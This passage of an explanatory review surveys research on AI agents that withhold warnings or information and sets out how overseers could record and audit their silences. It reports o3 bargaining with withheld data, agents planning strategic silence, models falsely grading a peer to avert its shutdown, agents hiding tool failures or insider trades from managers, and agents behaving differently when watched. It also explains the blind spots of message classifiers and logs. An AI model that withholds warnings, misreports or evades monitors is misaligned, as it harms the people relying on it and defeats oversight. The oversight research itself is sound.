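The private notes that agents wrote each round are better evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first. They found such phrases in 39.3 percent of o3's notes, 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 percent of o3-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. The o3-mini agents hardly ever wrote about withholding, yet they did very badly in the same runs, averaging only 27 tasks.

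The phrase search is crude, because an agent can write "leverage" without meaning to bargain. But one o3 agent did call a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and another planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could keep what it needed. The second agent planned to withhold information because it misunderstood the rules, which let it keep a copy of anything it sent. It may have carried over a habit from situations in which giving something away means losing it.

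The response rates are less reliable than the task totals. In a later table, o3-mini's response rate is 70.5 percent instead of 94.6, for runs with the same task total. In another test with twenty agents, every response rate, including the simple program's, is 85 percent of its value with ten agents. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern. But the main reason to doubt that o3-mini was withholding information on purpose is the drop from 103 tasks to 35, which does not depend on these rates.

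### What a small payment changed

Yadav and colleagues then paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of a task's value. The o3 groups completed 100 tasks, up from 34. GPT-5-mini improved by 75 percent and DeepSeek-R1 by 47 percent, while the two models that already cooperated well hardly changed.

By these figures, only about half of o3's improvement came from having more tasks ready. Its agents also submitted a larger share of their ready tasks, up from 45 to 77 percent, although the bonus did not reward submission. The improvement therefore does not by itself show that o3 had been able to share all along and only needed an incentive.

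Clearer instructions helped too. When the prompt listed three steps (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once), GPT-5-mini's total doubled, a bigger improvement than the bonus produced. Its agents may not have understood that "cooperate" meant answering every request. An instruction that lists the hazards to report may likewise work better than a general instruction to keep the team safe.

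Paying for warnings would be riskier than paying for shared data. The company's software could check that a piece of data was genuine, and it ignored duplicates, so agents couldn't earn money by sending the same piece repeatedly. An overseer often cannot check a warning so easily, so a bonus could encourage false alarms.

### Planned silence in a shared settlement

Agents in Yadav's experiment knew that a colleague wanted the information because the colleague asked for it, but a danger warning usually has to come unprompted. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, studies agents that could decide whether to send anything. Shi's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the experiment in detail.

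Four agents, all using GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, explore four regions around a settlement. The settlement starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one of each per round, so without deliveries the water would run out before the ten rounds end. Only agents in a region see what happens there. They may find resources, a drain on supplies, or a threat that will do damage in a later round.

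In each round, an agent writes a plan that no other agent can read. It may then send one public and one private message before it acts. The prompt does not mention honesty or deception and does not require any messages. Each agent has a one-sentence goal. *Aligned* agents must ensure that the settlement survives, and *competitive* agents must end with the most resources. Mixed groups have two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that must visit every region.

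Shi and colleagues ran 50 trials with each kind of group, which gave 6,000 *agent-rounds* (one agent in one round). A program compared each message with a log of what the sender had seen. A second language model then read the agent's private plan and judged whether the agent had intended to deceive. It counted a deception as *premeditated* if the plan matched what the agent did. Plans to withhold information also counted.

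| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent-round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Checkable messages that were deceptive | 28.7% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| Agent-rounds with premeditated deception | 4.8% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Share of these with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Competitive agents planned to withhold information and sent no deceptive message in about 23 percent of all agent-rounds, compared with about 3 percent for aligned agents. This is the clearest evidence of strategic silence in a language model, because the agents wrote down their intention and the silence served a goal. However, the researchers had given them a motive and had not instructed them to report, so the agents broke no rule.

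Some agents in these rounds sent truthful but incomplete reports instead of staying silent, and the published figures do not separate the two. They also do not separate withheld threats from withheld food locations. The rate for danger warnings could be quite different, because keeping quiet about food helps a competitive agent gather more of it, while hiding a threat to the settlement may help no one. All the aligned and mixed groups kept their settlements alive, as did 47 of the 50 competitive groups.

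The aligned agents probably deceived less often than their high rate of messages labelled deceptive suggests. The program labelled a report as fabricated if the sender had not seen what it reported, even if another agent had truthfully told the sender about it. Such reports rose from 5–15 percent of messages in the first round to 31–41 percent in the last. Shi links this rise to growing pressure as supplies fall, but agents would also have more second-hand news to pass on in later rounds.

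### Why reading the messages is not enough

Many proposed monitors are *message classifiers*, programs that label each message as honest or deceptive. A classifier can label only what an agent sends. The competitive agents showed premeditated deception in about 493 agent-rounds but sent no deceptive message in about 458 of them. A perfect classifier would have found deception in only about 35.

Per 100 agent-rounds, aligned agents sent about 23 deceptive messages and competitive agents about 8. An overseer who relied on these counts would trust the competitive group more, although its agents planned to deceive about five times as often. The competitive agents sent fewer deceptive messages partly because they sent half as many messages overall.

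Truthful but incomplete reports cause a similar problem. "There is food in the forest" is true even if the sender has also seen a threat there. To detect the omission, the classifier needs access to what the sender saw, as Shi's program had. It also needs a rule for what the sender should have reported, because no sender reports everything it sees.

Reading the private plans catches some of this, but a plan is the agent's own account of its intentions, and many of the false reports by aligned agents had no matching plan. Shi's procedure also recorded no deception when an agent saw a threat, left it out of its plan and sent no message. These figures therefore exclude silence due to habit, overload or misjudged relevance, and cannot show that most silence is strategic.

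Requiring agents to send a message every round may not solve the problem, because the messages can be false. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested games in which every agent had to announce its next move. In one game the players share a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to promise to order a cheap meal and then order an expensive one. Agents using GPT-5.2 broke their promise 97 percent of the time, and in nearly all of those cases they had already planned to. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its promise 27 percent of the time in this game and never in another game, where the group did only as well as its weakest contributor.

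Requiring agents to send messages may therefore replace some silence with false statements, as the economics of disclosure would suggest when nobody can check a report. Shi and colleagues go further and describe planned deception as shifting from false commitments to withholding when agents can stay silent. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and rewards, so they do not establish that the same agent would make that switch. Compulsory messages would still give the overseer something to check, even if some were false.

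### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Agents can fail to share vital facts even when they have the same goal. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the *hidden-profile* test, which psychologists developed for human groups. Every member of the group receives some shared facts that point to a wrong answer, and some facts that no other member has, which point to the right answer when the group combines them. The agents are not told that their information differs.

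In one task, four agents must choose where to send people during an emergency. They all know that one town is across a bridge, that another is through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths up a hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is the hill, which also has a driveway.

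Li and colleagues first tested GPT-4.1 and people on this task and two similar ones. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73 percent of the time when it had all the facts, but only 23 percent of the time when the facts were divided among four agents who then discussed them. Human groups pooled facts better, choosing correctly 60 percent of the time with all the facts and 39 percent after discussing divided ones. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, single agents with all the facts averaged 81 percent, and groups with divided facts averaged 30 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best group score, 67 percent, but scored 98 percent with all the facts.

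These scores measure final decisions, so a wrong answer may mean that an agent didn't mention its fact or that the others ignored it. Li and colleagues mainly blame the discussion. Agents could use a fact once someone had stated it, but they settled on an answer using the facts they all had, without asking what else the others knew. Different prompts and longer discussions did not close the gap, and larger groups did worse.

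In the tunnel example, agents that communicate only when they perceive risk could miss the danger, because it becomes visible only when someone combines two facts. A truck heading for a tunnel is not alarming, and a fire that has blocked a truck somewhere is not obviously relevant to the choice. Each agent could estimate the danger reasonably from what it knows, stay below its threshold and correctly send nothing. Lowering the threshold might help a little, but routinely sharing facts that do not look dangerous would help more.

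Agents may also drop a correct answer after hearing from the others. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed group discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. Many of the errors appeared only after agents had seen one another's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. Since the collection contains only failures, it doesn't show how often this happens. In a warning system, an agent that sees a hazard might keep quiet because three others have reported no danger.

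Two 2026 papers treat the decision to send a message as a separate step that comes before writing it and can itself go wrong. *Communication Boundary Control for Safer Multi-Agent Language Agents* lists errors that include failing to warn, warning the wrong recipient and warning on weak evidence. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes mechanisms that could produce these errors. An agent may judge a message by how much it tells the recipient in general, and so discard a short one that would change the recipient's decision. For example, "aisle 3 is wet" contains less information than a full stock list, but matters more to a robot about to enter aisle 3. The agent may also drop the warning from its shortlist of possible messages before estimating its value, or fail to distinguish two situations that call for different messages.

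The evidence in both papers comes from small artificial cases built to trigger each error. These cases show how an agent could fail to warn, but not how often agents in real use do. Figures from real systems are too coarse to measure that rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of failures were miscoordination between agents, a category that includes withheld information, misunderstandings and failure to ask questions.

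Some messages go missing through no fault of the agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately caused communication faults, including lost messages, in teams of language-model agents. The paper treats the origin of a fault separately from what the receiving agent can observe.

### Reports to an overseer

The next experiments concern what agents tell the people in charge. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a fictional company gives a model a task that could lead to the shutdown of another AI agent, its *peer*. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* details one scenario, in which the model must grade twenty of the peer's answers. Company policy requires shutting down any agent that scores below a threshold, such as 80 percent, and an honest grade would put the peer below it. The model has a record of how well the two have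 cooperated, but nobody has asked it to protect the peer.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking a peer's wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a shutdown. All eight models in the study protected peers in some way, at rates of up to 99 percent. The 99 percent figure covers several kinds of behaviour, so it is not a rate for false grading.

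False grading differs from silence because the overseer receives a report. But an agent that communicates only when it perceives risk could do something very similar by lowering its own estimate of the danger until no warning was due. It would still be obeying its trigger rule, so the overseer would have to recalculate the estimate from the original evidence to detect the problem. An open refusal to grade is much easier to handle, because the overseer can see that the grade is missing.

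*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, found an effect in the same direction as the original in most scenarios across five of the models. The size of the effect was less consistent, differing from the original by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. When the replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the models distorted their reports about as much. The behaviour could therefore come from a general reluctance to cause harm by reporting a poor result, rather than from loyalty among AI systems. That reluctance might also affect warnings that would get somebody into trouble.

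Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied a more ordinary kind of concealment. They asked 11 models to answer questions from a file but disabled the tool for reading it. The agents received an error message, which was direct evidence that they could not do the task as asked. The share of cases in which they still answered without mentioning the failure ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi-K2. In other tasks, some agents created a fake copy of a file they could not download.

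No one had given these agents a reason to deceive. The most likely explanation is that they had learned to supply a complete answer, and the form of the task strengthened the habit. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed problems more often when a task required a strict format, such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to report them. Changing the prompt reduced concealment only a little. This is worrying for warning systems, because an agent whose hazard sensor has failed might likewise report "no hazard" instead of reporting the failure.

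Agents can also conceal things as a team. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that managed investments, received confidential news of a merger and had to explain any trade to their manager. Single agents traded on the news in 35.4 percent of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2 percent. Single agents hid the real reason, even when the manager asked directly, in 31.0 percent of all runs, and teams did so in 62.2 percent.

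In these figures, teams deceive about twice as often as single agents, mostly because they make improper trades more often. Among runs with an improper trade, single agents kept up the deception in about 88 percent and teams in about 91 percent. The averages include runs whose prompts told the agents to be ruthless or to maximise profit. Further training on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, reduced the teams' rate of sustained deception from 62 to 30 percent. This suggests that designers can partly train such behaviour out of agents.

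### How close this comes to a withheld warning

The table ranks the main experiments by how closely they resemble the case of an agent that knows of a danger and warns no one. The causes in the last column are inferences, and other causes could also explain most of the results.

| Experiment | What agents left out | Danger or fault involved | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | What they had seen in their region | Sometimes a threat to the settlement | Strategy |
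| Guo and colleagues | The failure of their own tool | A fault, but no physical danger | Learned habit |
| *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* | A peer's failing grade | Poor performance | Strategy, or reluctance to cause harm |
| Li and colleagues | Facts that only they had | Hazards in some tasks | Misjudged relevance |
| Yadav and colleagues | Data that others requested | None | Bargaining in o3, overload in o3-mini |

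The settlement comes first because its agents could stay silent, and sometimes planned to, while a shared danger was growing. Yadav's experiment has the clearest instruction to send messages, but it comes last because nothing was at risk. An experiment that combined that instruction with the settlement's threats would be a much better test than either.

An agent's written reasoning alone cannot establish whether its behaviour comes from habit or strategy. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, nine models broke public promises in about 57 percent of scenarios, and most of the models showed no awareness in their reasoning that they were doing so. An agent can therefore act in its own interest without writing down a plan.

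Researchers could learn more by changing the conditions. They could let only one agent see a hazard, explicitly order it to report what it sees, and then vary one thing at a time. If the agent warned more often when it had fewer other messages to handle, incapacity would be the likely cause of its silence. If it warned more often after learning that a colleague was heading for the hazard, it had probably misjudged the hazard's relevance. If it warned less often when warning had a downside for it, or when it believed nobody was watching, that would suggest it was withholding warnings strategically. If none of these changes affected its silence, the silence would look like habit.

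Such a test would also need current models. Yadav's eight models all date from 2025, and Shi's settlement used only GPT-5.4. The newest model in any of these experiments is Kimi K3, in the peer-preservation replication, and no experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026. The overload in o3-mini may well have disappeared in models that can manage much longer tasks. The trend for the other causes is unclear. In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

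## What an overseer must record to check a silence

Researchers who test agents know what each agent saw because they placed the hazard themselves. An overseer of deployed agents has to work this out from records. But many recorders keep data only when a measurement passes a threshold, so they can miss a danger just as a risk-triggered agent can.

### Crash recorders and the collisions they miss

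The most widespread recorder of this kind is the *event data recorder* in a car. It continuously measures speed, braking and other quantities, but keeps only the last few seconds in temporary memory. When it detects a crash, it copies those seconds into permanent memory. European rules have required a recorder in every new car since July 2024. The United States has no such requirement, but NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in its rule *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5 percent of model year 2021 light vehicles have one that meets federal standards.

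UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets the triggers. A recorder must store an event if

- the car's forward or sideways speed changes by more than 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds,
- an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset activates, or
- a safety device for pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

The United States uses the same speed threshold. In *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording* (2025), the German accident reconstruction expert Weyde shows that this threshold misses collisions with pedestrians. In one case, a Volkswagen Touran hit and killed a pedestrian at 100 kilometres an hour, but its event data recorder stored nothing. A second recorder in the vehicle showed that the impact had slowed the car by only about 6 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds.

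The car slowed so little because it was much heavier than the pedestrian. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 100 kilometres an hour and carries the pedestrian along, it loses only about 5 kilometres an hour. It would have to be going nearly 160 to lose 8. In tests that Weyde reports, hitting an 80-kilogram dummy never slowed a car enough to reach the threshold. These tests don't measure what share of real pedestrian collisions goes unrecorded, but the physics suggests the share is large among cars without a pop-up bonnet or similar device.

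The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), like the UN regulation, defines an event as an occurrence that meets the trigger threshold or sets off a restraint. By that definition, the fatal collision at 100 kilometres an hour was not an event. Investigators therefore cannot count missed collisions from the recorders alone and need an outside source, such as police reports.

Weyde and Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute prefer a trigger based on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. When a car hits a pedestrian, its acceleration jumps within a few thousandths of a second, though its speed hardly changes. In their tests, collisions above 15 kilometres an hour were clearly recognisable from the jerk, but they want more tests before regulators adopt the trigger.

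UNECE's *Input for EDR Step 3 topics* lists better detection of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists among the European Commission's priorities for a future revision. A proposed amendment, UNECE's *UN R160* (2026), would add triggers for rollovers and automatic emergency braking. The braking trigger would presumably help only if the car detected the obstacle.

More sensitive triggers also fill the memory sooner. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, reject a trigger based on sudden deceleration as too sensitive for a recorder that has to store data for several months.

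An overseer looking for a withheld warning also needs a record that starts well before any collision, because that is when the warning was due. US rules have required crash recorders in cars to keep data from the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In a study for NHTSA, such records missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of crashes at junctions and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. The 2024 rule extends the record to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, raising the number of readings for each quantity from 11 to 201. Its compliance date was September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) proposes phasing the change in from September 2028 to 2031.

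### The duty to log under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a broader duty for *high-risk* AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medical devices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses it in a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may pose a risk, monitor it after it goes on sale and oversee its operation.

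Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use such a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

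Article 12 leaves designers to work out which events are relevant to risk. If a robot logged only the moments its own software rated as risky, the log would omit every danger the software had missed.

### When the log and the warning share an estimate

Suppose a warehouse robot meets 1,000 dangers and underestimates 50 of them, so it sends no warnings about those 50 and logs no evidence that warnings were due. An overseer who compares its 950 warnings with its 950 logged dangers finds a warning for every logged danger, so the robot seems to have a perfect record. The overseer would find the same thing if the robot had detected the other 50 dangers but lowered its estimates to avoid sending warnings.

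A second estimate of the risk, made with different sensors and software, would reveal most of the missing cases. If it also misses 5 percent of dangers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the robot's, both would miss only two or three of the 1,000 dangers. Mistakes are often related, though. Two cameras in the same dark aisle may miss the same spill, so a different type of sensor is more useful than another camera.

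The overseer can also estimate the danger in hindsight. At the time, robot A knew only robot B's last reported position. With both robots' logs, the overseer can calculate how far apart they actually were at every moment and pick out the near misses, without relying on either robot's estimate of the risk. This method requires accurate clocks and positions, and it cannot reveal a spill that neither robot recorded.

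### A trigger record, field by field

A trigger record has an entry for every check, even one that leads to no message. The table shows such an entry for one of Book and Bradley's drones, which is hovering 4 metres from a neighbour that last heard from it 2 seconds ago.

| Field | Example | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.2 | No danger and unperceived danger, by comparison with other records of that moment |
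| Inputs | Distance 4 m, both hovering, last message 2 s ago, sensors working | No danger and unperceived danger |
| Estimated risk | 0.51 | Unperceived danger and a withheld warning |
| Threshold | 0.40 | Unperceived danger and a withheld warning |
| Rule version | 12 | A withheld warning and obedience to a changed rule |
| Decision | Stay silent | A withheld warning and a lost one |
| Recipient | Drone B | A lost warning and one sent to the wrong agent |
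| Delivery | No message sent | A lost warning and one that arrived |
| Sequence number | 48,213 | A quiet period and a deleted entry |

This entry shows a withheld warning, because the estimated risk was above the threshold and the drone sent nothing. The overseer can also check the estimate by applying Book and Bradley's formulas to these inputs. They give an uncertainty risk of 0.43 and a kinematic risk of 0.14, which combine to 0.51.

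If the entry showed an estimate of 0.30 with the same inputs, the recalculation would reveal a software error or a false estimate. If the inputs put the neighbour 12 metres away while the neighbour's own record put it at 4 metres, the drone had not perceived the danger. If the drone had sent a message but received no acknowledgement, the network had probably lost the message, which the neighbour's record could confirm. The overseer can reasonably conclude that there was no danger only if the inputs match the other records and the recalculated risk is low.

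The inputs should include the condition of the sensors, because a broken sensor can report that an occupied aisle is empty. UN Regulation No 160 similarly requires that if a sensor has failed at the time of a crash, the recorder store that fact.

The rule version matters because people change rules. If someone raised the threshold to 0.60 after complaints about false alarms, the same drone would be following its rule when it stayed silent at 0.51, and the fault would lie with the new threshold. An archived copy of each version lets the overseer repeat the calculation later.

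Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal deleted entries, but an overseer needs the timestamps to find skipped checks, because a check that never ran has no entry to number. An agent that checks its rule ten times a second should produce 36,000 entries an hour, about a tenth of a second apart.

A learned gate has no written threshold, so the record must include the version of the trained network and the probability of sending it calculated. If the gate then chooses at random, the record must also include the random number it used. A gate that sends with a probability of 90 percent still stays silent one time in ten, and without the random number the overseer could not tell whether a silence came from chance or a fault.

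### Writing the record outside the agent's control

An agent that writes its own record can enter 0.30 instead of 0.51, or change the inputs to match. Engineers can make a log *tamper-evident* by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match, so an overseer who already holds a recent fingerprint will detect the change. But this method can't detect an entry that was false when it was first written, because its fingerprint is valid.

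The Singapore Consensus companion report recommends more than tamper-evidence. For auditability, it advises logging an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and their outcomes, along with its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Those rejected plans would include a warning the agent considered and dropped, but not one it never considered, so a trigger record also has to show whether the agent considered a warning.

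The companion report states that monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. One of its examples is IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, in which auxiliary agents watch the main one. If the auxiliary agents use the same model as the main one, however, they may overlook the same hazards. The companion report also states that whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping their logs consistent with one another.

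For a drone or a warehouse robot, a separate recorder could copy the sensor data before it reaches the agent, along with the agent's outgoing messages. If the trigger rule is hand-written, the recorder can calculate the risk itself, so the agent doesn't have to add anything to the record. The recorder can store the entries on board and upload them while the robot charges, to avoid using radio capacity during operation. If each heartbeat carried the latest fingerprint, the overseer would notice if anyone later rewrote earlier entries.

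An overseer can require such recorders only for agents it has authority over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first situation, a warehouse owner could fit every robot with a recorder. Companies that share a warehouse would have to agree on a common format and on who may read the data. On the open internet, an overseer could record what its own agents received but not what other agents had seen.

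The Australian report makes no policy recommendations, but it advises organisations to identify which situation they are in, choose controls that fit it and recognise the limits of what they can control. It also warns that the demands on oversight may outpace people's ability to intervene. This is a problem for trigger records, because nobody can read 36,000 entries an hour.

### How many moments to check

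Suppose 1 moment in 1,000 is risky, and an agent withholds 10 percent of the warnings it should send. Then 1 moment in 10,000 contains a withheld warning. If an overseer checks n moments at random, the probability of finding none is

(1 − 0.0001)^n.

The overseer has to check about 30,000 moments for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case.

If an independent source has already identified the risky moments, 1 in 10 of them contains a withheld warning. The probability of finding none in n randomly chosen risky moments is then 0.9^n, which falls below 5 percent at n = 29. At one minute per check, this takes about half an hour instead of 500 hours.

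The agents still have to operate long enough to meet 29 separate dangers. If a robot checks its rule ten times a second and each danger lasts two seconds, one danger spans 20 checks. Those 20 checks count as one case, since the same fault or habit probably affects them all. If 1 moment in 1,000 is risky, a new danger begins about every 33 minutes, and 29 dangers take about 16 hours.

A real detector would make mistakes. Suppose it flags 95 percent of risky moments and 1 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 moments, it flags 95 of the 100 risky moments and 999 safe ones, so only about 1 flagged moment in 115 contains a withheld warning. The overseer has to check 344 flagged moments, far more than 29 but far fewer than 30,000. This assumes that the agent withholds no more often in the cases the detector misses. If both the agent and the detector do badly in dark aisles, the sample will make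 the agent look better than it is.

If an overseer checks 29 risky moments and finds no withheld warnings, the agent is unlikely to withhold warnings in 10 percent or more of such moments, but it may still do so at a lower rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent or more with the same confidence takes 299 risky moments, or about 300,000 moments chosen at random if one in a thousand is risky.

The agent should not be able to predict which moments the overseer will check. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that language-model agents write differently depending on whether their prompts describe them as monitored or alone. So it is safer to record every moment in the same way and choose afterwards which ones to check.

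### Three ways to keep a log

An overseer can log everything, log only when a trigger goes off, or keep a brief record of every check and add complete data for a few checks chosen at random. To compare their storage needs, suppose a robot checks its rule ten times a second for 24 hours, or 864,000 times. Each trigger record takes 100 bytes, and each camera image takes 100 kilobytes. The trigger goes off at 1 check in 1,000, and the random sample contains the same number of checks.

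| Scheme | Data per day | Privacy | Detection of withheld warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 gigabytes | Images of everyone the robot passes | Best, if someone can find the cases |
| Triggers only | 86 megabytes | Images only when the robot perceives danger | Poor, if the robot's own estimate sets the trigger |
| Thin log with random samples | 173 megabytes | Positions at all times, images at 1 check in 1,000 | Quick for near misses between robots, slow for other hazards |

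The thin log is by far the most efficient record for detecting near misses between robots. The overseer can combine the robots' positions, identify every risky moment and see whether a warning followed, without looking at any images.

Spills and other hazards appear only in the images, so the overseer depends on the random samples to check for them. If withheld warnings about such hazards occur at 1 moment in 10,000, collecting the 30,000 samples needed takes about 35 days at 864 samples a day. Sampling 1 check in 100 would shorten this to three and a half days and use only about 1 percent of the storage needed to log everything, but someone or something would still have to examine 30,000 images.

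The design could be improved by copying a crash recorder's temporary memory. The robot would hold all its images for a day and then overwrite them, unless an independent sensor, an accident or a worker's complaint triggered a lock on the relevant minutes. UN Regulation No 160 similarly forbids later events from overwriting the data from a crash in which an airbag deployed. Most images of workers would disappear within a day, but the overseer would have full data on the cases that other evidence identified.

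The UN regulation protects privacy by leaving out the car's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. But a trigger record must include the time and the agent's identity so that the overseer can compare one agent's record with another's. Robots' positions may also reveal where people were working. According to the companion report, logs can contain sensitive information and become targets for attackers, so they need their own protection.

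### Asking agents off the record

An overseer can also ask language-model agents what they think. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents answer differently when the other participant will not see the answer. Two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote an employee. Before each public message, the agent gave an answer that its prompt described as confidential. The experiment covered ten models, three scenarios and 750 discussions.

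Without added social pressure, one agent's confidential decision differed from its public one in about 3 percent of turns. When the prompt gave that agent something to gain by agreeing with the other, or something to lose by disagreeing, this rose to about 40 percent. Under that pressure, the rate was above 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had instructed the agents to agree. In the promotion scenario, one agent said confidentially that it had publicly sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still considered the evidence for promotion insufficient.

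A confidential question can therefore reveal an objection that an agent leaves out of its messages. The confidential answers are a second set of outputs for a different audience, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat them as a direct view of what a model believes. An agent might give yet another answer to an overseer with the power to shut it down. The experiment also concerned disagreement about decisions, not warnings of danger.

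*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of an agent that knows something and does not speak up. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, while up to three of them argued for a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer. Agents that privately gave the true answer publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9 percent of their turns. In most of the remaining turns, they ignored the false claim or hedged.

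Private questions would have shown an overseer that these agents knew better than their messages suggested, but would also have produced many wrong answers. When three agents argued for the false answer, 60.5 percent of the others gave it in private at the end, compared with 0.6 percent when none did. If several faulty robots kept reporting that an aisle was clear, asking the others privately might only confirm the mistake.

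The timing of the question also matters. Huang and colleagues asked their questions between rounds, so an agent might have changed its answer after it spoke. The problem is worse when an overseer asks about a silence an hour later. Asking at every check would avoid it, but would require running the model one extra time per check.

### Judgements that nobody can recalculate

Anyone with the inputs can recalculate the drones' risk score, because it comes from a formula. A language model's judgement of risk depends on billions of learned numbers and often on random word choices, so the same inputs can lead to a warning on one run and silence on the next. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company may have changed or withdrawn it by the time of the audit.

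The record for an agent that communicates only when it perceives risk should include all of the model's input, the exact version of the model and its settings. If that version is still available, the overseer can rerun it many times on that input. If it sends a warning in 95 of 100 runs, the original silence was unusual for that model, but the runs cannot show what caused it. If it stays silent in all 100, the silence was typical, which could mean that the model detected no danger or that it routinely withholds such warnings. Presenting the same evidence to people or to a different model could help the overseer tell which explanation is right.

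It is also unclear when a language model checks for danger, since it has no separate rule that runs ten times a second. A designer could make the agent fill in a short form at every step, listing the hazards it has seen, who needs to know and whether it has told them. This would produce regular records, but the agent would be reporting on itself. The form would need a space for "could not check", since Guo and colleagues found that agents hid failures more often when a task required a strict answer format.

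Even with a perfect record, an audit can't prevent the accident under investigation, because drones can collide within seconds and an audit takes hours or days. Audits can prevent later accidents if auditors find withheld warnings among near misses and someone then corrects the rule or retrains the agent.

To prevent the first accident, a system independent of the agents has to estimate risk while they are working and be able to intervene. In the warehouse, a system with ceiling cameras could track both robots and stop them if they came too close without a warning. It would need its own connection to the robots' brakes, because a timely alarm is useless if it does not reach anyone who can act, as at Überlingen. It would also need the robots' current positions at all times, and if the robots had to report these themselves, they would use much of the bandwidth their silence was meant to save.
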